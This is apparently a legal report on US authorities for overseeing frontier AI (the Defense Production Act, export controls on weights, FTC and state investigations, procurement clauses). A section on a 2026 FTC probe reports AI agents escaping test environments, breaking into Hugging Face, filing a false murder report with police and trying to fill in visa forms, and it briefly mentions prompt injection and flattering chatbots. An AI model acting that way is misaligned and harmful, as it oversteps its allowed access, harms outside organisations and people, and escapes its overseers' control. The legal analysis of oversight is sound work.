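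*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* suggests that AI companies could use section 708 to share information about dangerous capabilities, carry out joint safety research and adopt common standards. They could also agree to pause, or to limit how quickly they scale up training runs. They might agree that every new model must pass the same tests before release, and show each other the results. Without section 708, a rival or a customer could challenge such an agreement as a conspiracy to keep products off the market.

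The government must approve any agreement, and the attorney general must first find, after consulting the chair of the FTC, that the companies could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition. An agreement to exchange test results would meet that standard more easily than one to delay new models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used such agreements to let manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate and share information, which shows that the procedure can work in a crisis.

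Section 708 doesn't let the government force a developer to join an agreement. A developer that stayed out would lose only the antitrust defence, which it wouldn't need if it was acting alone. The companies most willing to share results would probably sign first, so the government might learn least about the developers it most needed to question.

The Act could also help the government recruit people who understand the results. Section 703 lets agencies hire experts outside the normal civil service process and pay them more, which could matter to an office as small as CAISI. Section 710 allows a reserve of executives who would join the government in an emergency, but after years of poor funding and management, no unit is active.

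### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950 and has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The second lapse began when the Act expired on 30 September 2025 and lasted until Congress revived it that November. Congress set the new expiry date at 30 January 2026 and later moved it to 30 September 2026.

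The main proposal for a longer renewal is the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which Representative Warren Davidson and four colleagues from both parties introduced in February. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April. The bill would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing a demand under section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000, and the fine for breaching confidentiality by the same amount. It would also bar the president from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, which might protect some of the user conversations that developers keep.

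The bill contains little about AI. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the committee that coordinates the Act's use across government. The subcommittee would decide which technologies to study, but would have to consider AI and five other fields, including biotechnology and semiconductors. It would analyse how those technologies affect national defence and how government and industry could use them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill neither authorises officials to test models nor revives the reporting duty.

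By mid-August the bill had no Senate counterpart. Davidson had also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill with his *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

Congress instead passed a short extension as part of a law that mainly kept the government funded. Section 2004 of that law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and President Trump signed it on 2 September.

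On 3 December the Defense Production Act was still in force but due to expire in eight days. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office was preparing for another temporary funding law that would run to 31 March 2027. Such a law could extend the Act again, but only if Congress included a clause to do so. It would also leave any larger changes to the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses.

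Congress made section 708 and three other provisions permanent, so they survive if the Act lapses, but it did not make section 705 permanent. Section 705 gives the president the power to collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so the government might claim that it could keep questioning developers after a lapse. A developer would answer that the expiry clause ends section 705 with the rest of Title VII, and that the extra two years at most let officials finish inquiries into what companies did while the Act was in force.

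## How export controls came to cover model weights, 2018 to 2025

BIS, the agency that questioned developers under the Defense Production Act, also decides which American technology can leave the country. Its export powers don't expire, and they carry much heavier penalties than the Act does, with up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation. In January 2025 BIS used these powers to issue a rule controlling the weights of frontier models. It abandoned the rule four months later, before companies had to comply, but it still has the powers, which could support testing demands that section 705 doesn't clearly cover.

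### The statute and the control list

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The previous export statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the controls running under emergency powers. The 2018 Act lets the Commerce Department regulate exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Commerce can require licences and take "any other action necessary" to carry out the Act, unless another law prohibits it. It can also skip public notice and comment, so a new control can take effect immediately. The Act also allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

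BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. Items can be software and data as well as machines. The regulations include a control list of more than 3,000 items, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. Each entry has a classification number and specifies which exports need a licence. Early entries for AI were very narrow. In January 2020, for example, BIS controlled certain software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery.

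An item that isn't on the list may still need a licence because of who will use it or what they will use it for. Some of these end-use controls apply when an exporter knows or has reason to suspect that an item will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Others cover military users in particular countries. A separate rule requires "US persons", including companies, to get a licence before supporting such weapons programmes, even if they export nothing.

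### Deemed exports and published material

Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. If weights are controlled technology, a developer that lets a Chinese engineer in San Francisco copy them has exported them to China. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so this rule could affect their daily work more than any limit on overseas data centres.

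Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to model weights is probably a release of technology. The essay notes that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A developer might compare weights to object code because they also tell a computer what to do. It is harder to say whether someone who only sends prompts to a model receives any technology, and that question became central to the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

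The regulations generally don't cover software or technology that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. This exclusion protects open-source software and much university research. It also helps BIS avoid First Amendment challenges like those that defeated its restrictions on publishing encryption software in the 1990s.

### The 2022 letter to Nvidia

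BIS can control an export without writing a rule by sending one company an is-informed letter, which notifies it that it now needs a licence. On 26 August 2022 it sent the chipmaker Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for any future export of the A100 chip, or the forthcoming H100, to Russia or China, including Hong Kong. The requirement took effect immediately, according to the Nvidia filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported that the letter also covered future Nvidia chips that matched the A100's peak performance and chip-to-chip communication speed.

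The government said it was acting on the risk that the chips would reach a military user or serve a military purpose. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) identified the legal basis as an end-use control and said BIS rarely sent such letters. The public learned of this letter five days later, when Nvidia told investors it could lose up to $400 million in sales. Its competitor AMD also reported new restrictions, according to Fortune (2022). A privately owned AI developer might not have to disclose such a letter.

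Six weeks after writing to Nvidia, BIS issued a general rule on advanced chips. Nvidia then modified its chips to comply and sold the new versions to China until BIS restricted those too in October 2023. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip to get around a limit, she would control the new version "the very next day". BIS could likewise send a letter about one AI model, then issue a rule covering all models of similar ability.

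### From a licence to a test

An is-informed letter or an entry on the control list requires a company to get a licence, but neither orders it to test anything. For example, an American developer might want to put a copy of its new model in a data centre in Singapore so that customers there get faster answers. If the weights need a licence, the developer must apply for one, and BIS can refuse it, grant it or grant it with conditions.

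One condition might require the developer to keep the weights on its own machines. Another might require that CAISI test the hacking abilities of a version of the model without the usual refusals before the copy leaves the United States. This second condition would work much like a test order combined with model access, except that the developer could avoid it by giving up the Singapore copy.

BIS would have a fairly good legal argument for the testing condition. The Act's policy is to restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country and so harm American security. BIS can hardly judge this without knowing what a model can do. BIS would also not need a warrant to examine the model, because the developer would have chosen to apply for the licence.

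However, the Act does not mention model testing, and BIS would find a testing condition harder to justify the less it related to foreign threats. BIS would struggle to explain why an export licence should require tests for racial bias or delay a release to American customers. Even then, the Act's exemption from most APA review would leave the developer few ways to challenge the condition.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

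The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before President Biden left office. The rule set worldwide limits on advanced chips and gave model weights a new number on the control list, 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

The new entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the threshold Biden had used for his reporting requirement. The total included fine-tuning but not collecting or preparing data. BIS called computing power a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not control smaller models because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

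In principle, the rule required a licence to send these weights to any country. It also applied to weights trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to American controls. But its exceptions covered most of what an American developer would want to do. They favoured companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

| What the developer wanted to do | Treatment under the rule |
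|---|---|
| Send weights to an American or listed-partner company, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | No licence if the storage site met security conditions |
| Send weights to a company based anywhere else | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |
| Store weights in Macau or an embargoed country, such as China or Russia | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |
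| Share weights with permanent foreign employees of an American or listed-partner company | No licence for the deemed export |
| Let foreign customers query a model on the developer's servers | No new restriction |
| Publish the weights | No control |

An American developer could therefore have kept a copy of the weights in its own secure data centre in Singapore without applying for a licence. BIS would normally have refused a licence to a Singaporean company that wanted to hold the weights itself. Because most frontier developers would have used the exceptions, BIS would have had few applications to which it could attach a testing condition. BIS did not make testing a condition of the exceptions, although it could have.

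### Open-weight models and benchmarks

BIS said it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because small companies and independent safety researchers relied on open models. Someone who modified a published model could keep the result private and still avoid the control if the extra training stayed below a limit that was never lower than 2 × 10^25 operations.

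The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, since a hostile government would have little reason to steal a model when it could download a better one. A closed model qualified if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence. The threshold could thus "float upwards", as the law firm ArentFox Schiff put it in *The Parting Blow*.

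Developers could decide for themselves whether a model qualified, using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI), or they could ask BIS to decide. This was the closest the rule came to capability testing. But the benchmarks measured general ability and were used to set a threshold in computational operations, and the rule did not require developers to find out whether their own models could help someone make a pathogen.

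### Security conditions for weights abroad

The conditions for storing weights abroad were much more demanding, and companies had until January 2026 to meet them. A data centre had to satisfy FedRAMP High, a strict federal standard for cloud computing, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Core server areas could not have windows. The site needed guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or an embargoed country.

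Weights had to sit on devices that no other organisation used. The operator also had to limit how quickly data could leave through every connection to them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully checked interface. For weights that fill 2 terabytes, the calculation is:

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds = about 127,000 bytes a second

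A busy chatbot service could easily send out more text than that, so its connection would have needed the narrow interface.

None of the conditions required anyone to test what a model could do. The yearly assessment covered the data centre, and the standard's "penetration tests" involve trying to break into the building and its computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that slowing the spread of weights would allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards, but the rule did not assign that work to anyone.

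### The rescission of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties were due to begin, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule "stifled American innovation". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement.

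The legal status of the AI Diffusion Rule was still unclear a year later. Harvard Law Review treated it as rescinded, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) said only that the Trump administration had adopted a policy of not enforcing it. If BIS never published the formal notice, entry 4E091 may still be in the regulations, though a company that had relied on the announcement would have strong grounds to object if BIS suddenly enforced it.

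The rescission did not affect the Act, the end-use controls, the deemed-export rule or the power to send is-informed letters. If BIS saw a risk of a prohibited end use, it could still send a letter requiring a licence for a particular model's weights, even if they were not on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also use 0Y521, a temporary holding category it had used for the geospatial software in 2020. BIS could publish technical thresholds there, so developers would know which models concerned the government.

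### Limits of the export power

Export controls apply to the transfer of a model, not to its development. A developer can train a model in Virginia, keep the weights there, let only citizens and permanent residents handle them, and sell access to Americans without BIS's permission. The developer would lose foreign staff and customers, which gives BIS some leverage. The AI Diffusion Rule gave up much of that leverage by allowing foreign employees to work with weights and foreign customers to query models in American data centres.

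Export controls also mostly do not cover purely domestic misuse. An American who uses an American model to attack a hospital in Ohio has not exported anything. The "US persons" rule fills a small part of this gap because it covers conduct as well as transfers. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* reports an argument that giving someone access to a model could sometimes count as unlawful support for a weapons programme. But the rule generally applies only if the company knows that its service may assist such a programme or BIS has warned it, so it is a poor basis for routine tests of every new model.

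The exclusion for published material means that a developer can post its weights online for everyone, including the Chinese military, without a licence, even though it may need one to send a single copy of unpublished weights to a secure building in Singapore. The AI Diffusion Rule expressly said that its data-centre conditions did not prevent "intentional publication" of weights. A developer could therefore escape a testing condition by publishing its model, though few companies would give away an asset worth billions of dollars to avoid a test. BIS could try to narrow the exclusion for the most dangerous models, at the risk of a First Amendment challenge.

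## Consumer-protection investigations of AI developers, 2023 to 2026

A developer that publishes its weights to avoid an export licence is still subject to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because consumer-protection law covers a company's conduct within the United States. Since 2023 the FTC has demanded information from most of the largest American developers. Such an investigation can end in a settlement like those with Facebook and Rite Aid, but the agency can learn a good deal about a company's models long before one is reached.

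The FTC has two main ways to collect information. A civil investigative demand requires a person or company to supply evidence about a suspected violation. A 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, requires a company to file a special report, even if the FTC doesn't suspect anyone of wrongdoing.

### Civil investigative demands

FTC staff who investigate unfair or deceptive practices must use civil investigative demands instead of ordinary subpoenas, according to the agency's overview of its powers (FTC, 2025). Under the governing section of the U.S. Code, the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that the recipient may have relevant material. It can then ask for documents, tangible things, written reports or answers, oral testimony, or any mix of these before it files a case.

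An FTC commissioner must sign each civil investigative demand under a resolution of the full commission. One resolution can cover a whole industry, so staff don't always need a new vote. In November 2023 the FTC passed a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI or claim to.

An FTC civil investigative demand must name the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate, and describe the documents sought clearly enough for the company to identify them. Someone at the company must swear that it has handed over everything the FTC asked for. Witnesses can bring a lawyer and can refuse a question only by claiming a legal right or privilege, such as the privilege against self-incrimination.

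A company that objects has 20 days, or until the demand's deadline if that is sooner, to petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. Staff can extend this period. In the meantime, the company can withhold the disputed material but must supply the rest. The commissioners, who authorised the demand, also decide the petition. The FTC normally publishes these petitions, which may discourage a company that wants to keep the investigation private. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand, and the court applies much the same lenient test as in *Morton Salt*.

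This power clearly covers test logs, but it is less certain to cover model weights. The statute defines documents to include any "tabulation" and covers tangible things separately, so the FTC could argue that a file of learned numbers fits either category. The developer would reply that a tabulation is something people read. The statute doesn't mention operating a company's product, so an FTC lawyer who wanted to query an unreleased model would have to rely on the words "tangible things" for the authority to do so.

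### Section 6(b) orders

Under section 6(b), the FTC can require "annual or special" reports, or written answers to specific questions, about a company's business, conduct, practices and management. It can use the answers for a study with no law-enforcement purpose. For example, it could ask all frontier developers how many hours of red-teaming they did before each release and which results delayed a launch.

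The commissioners vote on these orders. A company can file the same kind of petition against one, but ignoring an order is more expensive than ignoring a civil investigative demand, because the company owes a daily penalty starting 30 days after the FTC sends a notice of default. The FTC can't use this penalty when it investigates suspected unfair or deceptive practices, because Congress requires those investigations to follow the procedure for civil investigative demands.

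Recent orders have allowed 45 days for a reply. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) describes orders the FTC sent to nine companies on 28 October 2026, after a 2-0 vote. The orders concern prices and pay, not AI safety, but their definition of a document includes employees' conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A similar order to an AI developer could therefore cover its engineers' chatbot conversations about a safety test, even if they discussed the test nowhere else.

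### Confidentiality

FTC investigations are generally non-public, and federal law exempts companies' responses to civil investigative demands from freedom-of-information requests. The FTC can share confidential material with other enforcement agencies that agree to protect it. CAISI tests models, and its officials are best able to interpret test logs. But it enforces no law, so the FTC would probably need a developer's consent before sharing the logs with it.

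The FTC can publish parts of what it learns from 6(b) orders if this serves the public interest, but it cannot publish trade secrets. According to PPC Land (2025), the FTC promised in its 2025 study of chatbots to combine or anonymise confidential answers in its reports, and to give companies ten days' notice before most disclosures of material they had marked confidential.

### What counts as deceptive or unfair

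Under section 5, a statement or omission that misleads reasonable consumers is deceptive only if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed or that the company meant to mislead. A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false and no one has been hurt yet. It is enough that the practice is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to them or to competition don't outweigh.

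### A developer that advertises tests it never ran

Suppose a developer tells hospitals that outside biologists spent 300 hours checking whether its new model would help someone make a pathogen, when it had actually cancelled the work to meet its launch date. A reasonable hospital manager would believe the claim. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and a hospital with its own laboratory might well choose a model because of this one. The agency also expects a company that cites a particular kind of test to have that test on file. The case would depend on contracts, invoices, test logs and messages about the cancellation, all of which the FTC can obtain through a civil investigative demand.

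The case would be weaker if the claim appeared only in a technical paper that customers never read, and weaker still if the developer had said only that it took safety seriously. If the developer lied only to CAISI, it would not have misled consumers. It might have violated the criminal law on false statements to the federal government, but the FTC doesn't enforce that law.

### A dangerous model released without tests

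Another developer might release an equally capable model without safety tests and make no claims about its safety. The FTC considered a similar omission in its 1984 case against International Harvester, a tractor maker. Some of the company's tractors could spray hot fuel when a farmer removed the fuel cap, and the company had not given an adequate warning. The FTC held that saying nothing was not deceptive in this case, because almost any seller leaves out some fact about its product. But it found the failure to warn unfair, even though few of the tractors had hurt anyone. It issued no order because the company had already started to notify owners.

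An unfairness case against an AI developer would be easiest to make if criminals had used its model to break into a hospital network and steal patients' bank details. The patients couldn't have avoided the harm because they didn't choose the model or know about it. The developer would point to the model's benefits for millions of users. The FTC could answer that testing would have delayed the model's release by only three weeks, so only the benefits from those three weeks should be weighed against the injury.

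The developer would also blame the criminals. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let the FTC proceed against a hotel group whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal guests' card details, and held that a company can be liable even if someone else caused the harm more directly. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* suggests that the FTC's many data-security cases could serve as a template for AI safety, and proposes settlements with individual developers as a stopgap until Congress creates a licensing system. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Wyndham failed to protect data its own customers had given it, whereas the patients had no dealings with the AI developer. The FTC's reasons for cancelling the Rytr order also suggest that its present leaders would want evidence of actual misuse, and perhaps evidence that the developer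 knew about it.

The word "likely" is a bigger obstacle for rare catastrophes. Suppose the developer's own staff put the chance that the model helps someone start an outbreak at 1 in 200, and expect such an outbreak to injure 100,000 people:

100,000 ÷ 200 = 500 expected injuries

Few people would accept a 0.5 per cent risk of such an outbreak from a consumer product, but a risk that small may not count as "likely". In its case against LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC argued that a low probability can be enough if the possible injury is large. The Eleventh Circuit doubted this in 2016, when it suspended the FTC's order during the appeal, because it did not read "likely" to include things with a low likelihood. Its final ruling in 2018 did not settle the question. The FTC therefore has a fairly good theory for common crimes such as theft and fraud, but a much weaker one for the biological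 and military dangers that most concern national-security officials. Harm to a military network may not even count as an injury to consumers.

### OpenAI, cloud partnerships and companion chatbots

The FTC's first known investigation of a frontier developer was of OpenAI, and its civil investigative demand became public in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT launched. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the FTC asked for OpenAI's advertisements, its statements about the limits of its products, and its research on how well consumers understood them. It also asked about the data leak that had led to Italy's action against ChatGPT, and about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

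The FTC asked OpenAI several questions about testing, including what policies it had for assessing risk and safety before releasing a new model, and what steps it had taken to find out whether its models made false or disparaging statements about real people. It also asked for complaints about specific cases of the harms that OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-4 had listed as "safety challenges". Candid test results help investigators decide what to ask, which gives companies a reason to publish less candid reports. No public charge against OpenAI followed.

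In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to study competition, in particular the billions of dollars that cloud companies had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. The orders asked for the investment agreements and for information about oversight rights and decisions on new product releases. The answers could show whether an investor had pushed for an early launch, but the FTC did not ask what the models could do. About a year later, its staff published a report.

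The FTC's September 2025 orders on companion chatbots came much closer to demanding test results. The commission voted 3 to 0 to send them to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment", particularly on children and teenagers. PPC Land reports that the companies had to describe their testing procedures and red-team exercises, the safeguards they had considered for each age group, and the qualifications of the people in charge of research.

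The orders required some new work, because the companies had to supply monthly figures on users, revenue and complaints by age group, which some of them may never have calculated. But the companies only had to describe past tests, not run new ones. A company that had never tested its chatbot on conversations about self-harm could comply by saying so, though the FTC might use the admission in a later case.

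### The investigation of 2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

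*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also includes METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both used METR to analyse incidents involving their agents. The FTC can charge only businesses run for their own profit or that of their members, so it may well be unable to charge METR. But it can send a civil investigative demand to any legal entity with relevant information. METR's files could be especially useful because they contain an outsider's findings about models that the FTC cannot examine itself.

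The FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long and calls for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The FTC has not published the demands, and this description of their contents first came from one unnamed person. If it is accurate, the FTC will probably receive records about unreleased models, since several of the incidents happened while companies were testing such models. The same person said that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow.

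On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing the same day and warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By 4 November the FTC had announced neither charges nor a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

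Marketing claims look like the FTC's easier case. The best-known victims so far are organizations rather than ordinary consumers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model sent a false report of a murder to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company's agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website, Infobae reports. These incidents could still support a deception case if a company had told customers that its agents stayed within their instructions. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has taken the view that the logs show systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. That view makes it harder for a company to disclaim responsibility, but it might help one that had promised customers its agents would do as they were told.

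### State attorneys general

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and most attorneys general can issue investigative demands to enforce it. They don't need the FTC's agreement, and a change of president doesn't end their cases. In December 2024 the attorney general of Texas opened investigations of Character.AI and 14 other companies under a state law on children's privacy. In August 2025 he extended his inquiries to chatbots allegedly marketed as mental-health services and sent demands to Meta and Character.AI.

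Texas had already questioned the test results of Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained serious inventions. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces did not admit wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figure or to have an independent auditor check it. The settlement is a small example of how governments can use the deception test to make companies explain the measurements they advertise.

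In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general also asked for tests directly, in a letter to leading AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked the companies to test models for this behavior before release and to let independent evaluators publish findings without the company's approval. The letter was not legally binding, but it gave the companies notice of what prosecutors might later call reasonable care. On 14 October 2026, the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT for children.

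### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Delaware and California got further with OpenAI by using charity law. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later put its business in a subsidiary. When it planned to turn the subsidiary into a more conventional company, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both must ensure that charitable assets keep serving their charitable purpose, and either could have sued to block the plan.

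In October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, on several conditions. The non-profit kept control of the new company. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. A safety committee of the non-profit can require further safeguards, including stopping a model's release. The committee's chairman sits on the non-profit's board but not on the company's. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to this structure.

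This is close to a release hold, but OpenAI's own committee decides whether to use it. The conditions don't set tests that a model must pass or let state officials query a model. The attorneys general could enforce them if, for example, the company launched a model that the committee had ordered it to withhold. Other states could not easily obtain similar conditions. The two attorneys general had this leverage only because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to reorganise, and Google, Meta and xAI are not charities.

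### From records to the model

An investigator who has read a developer's logs may still want to put new questions to the model. FTC staff can do this by opening an account if the model is on sale. If it is unreleased, a lawsuit may work better than an investigation. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" relevant electronic data or tangible things that the other side holds. In a lawsuit over a developer's claims about its model's hacking abilities, the FTC could ask the judge to let its expert test the model under supervision.

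The judge would weigh the request against its cost and the risk to trade secrets, and would probably start with the least intrusive option, such as a week of queries on the developer's premises. The FTC would also need a claim strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss, which could take months. By then the model might be on sale or obsolete. Even so, a lawsuit would give the FTC express authority to test, which the statute on civil investigative demands does not.

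### Demands that punish speech

Judges usually do not hear a recipient's objections to a civil investigative demand until the enforcement case, because the demand carries no penalty until a court enforces it. They have made an exception when a demand appeared to punish speech. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, reported in November 2023 that advertisements on X had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued, and the Texas attorney general began investigating Media Matters. A federal judge in Washington blocked his demand for documents because it was probably retaliation, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2025.

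That same month the FTC sent Media Matters its own civil investigative demand, saying it was investigating possible collusion in advertising boycotts. In August 2025 another judge in Washington blocked this demand too. In *Media Matters v. FTC*, she considered the breadth of the demand and what Ferguson and people he later hired had said about the group, and found that the agency was likely retaliating for the group's reporting on X. The ruling was preliminary and did not finally decide the case. The FTC appealed.

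In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general had demanded records, including donors' identities, from a group of pregnancy centres that oppose abortion. The Supreme Court let the group bring its constitutional challenge in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce the demand, because asking for donors' names could itself discourage people from supporting the group. The Court did not decide whether the demand was lawful.

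To use these rulings, an AI developer would have to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the demand would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the government made the demand because of that speech. Anthropic told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, which hints at such an argument. But the FTC could point to a series of security incidents, and it sent OpenAI a demand of similar length on the same day. METR would have a better case if it received a broad demand soon after publishing criticism that the government disliked, since publishing evaluations is its main work. A narrow request for METR's records of one incident would be much harder to call retaliation.

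## Testing terms in government contracts, 2024 to 2026

An AI company can contest an FTC demand in court, but it has much weaker grounds to challenge a contract term that it accepted in return for payment. An agency buying an AI system first publishes a solicitation describing what it needs and the terms it will attach. Those terms can require the seller to hand over test results, let government staff query the model, or give notice before replacing the model with a new version. A company that dislikes the terms can ask for changes or forgo the sale. If it signs and then refuses a required test, it breaches the contract, and the agency can end the deal without proving that the company broke any law.

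A seller that invents test results can lose the contract and also be liable under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The false information must matter to the government's decision to pay, which is easier to show if the contract required the tests.

The standard contract terms for commercial products already let the government inspect or test whatever a seller delivers, which works for goods such as helmets. But a chatbot usually runs on the seller's computers and changes whenever the seller updates it, so agencies need more specific terms to test one properly.

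### White House instructions to agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells agencies how to buy AI. In March 2024, its memorandum M-24-10 encouraged them to require test results, including those from red-teaming, when buying generative AI, particularly dual-use foundation models, the category in Biden's reporting order. Memorandum M-24-18 set out more detailed purchasing terms in September 2024. It had applied to new solicitations for eleven days when the Trump administration replaced it on 3 April 2025.

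The replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, are still in force and keep much of the testing. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI, roughly any system that strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety, before they use it. An agency that can't see a model's code or data can test it by querying the service and observing the answers. Contracts should let the agency evaluate the system regularly and require the seller to notify the agency before adding new AI features. OMB's memoranda bind agencies, not companies, so a developer has no obligation under them until an agency writes these terms into its contract.

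OMB issued a third memorandum, M-26-04, on 11 December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". The order limits agencies to large language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the memorandum does not ban any particular model but requires vendors to tell agencies how they built, trained or modified their models. It is therefore a demand for records, and a mild one because Trump's order told OMB to avoid requiring model weights where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies. The memorandum exempts national security systems and models that agencies acquire under free, open-source licences.

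### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys software and other common goods for much of the government, went further than OMB. It published a draft clause in March 2026, a milder version in June and the final text on 28 September. The final clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA planned to include it in its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

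FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the main testing right, which lets officials run automated tests of a model's safety, accuracy and bias, look for "unsolicited ideological content", and check anything else they choose. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), described the tests in more detail. It would have required contractors to supply tools for running the government's benchmarks automatically, and would have let the government keep its questions and methods secret. Secrecy makes a test more reliable because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them.

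| Subject | March 2026 draft | Clause in force since 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests | At any time, on the system as set up for government users | Automated assessments of the LLM |
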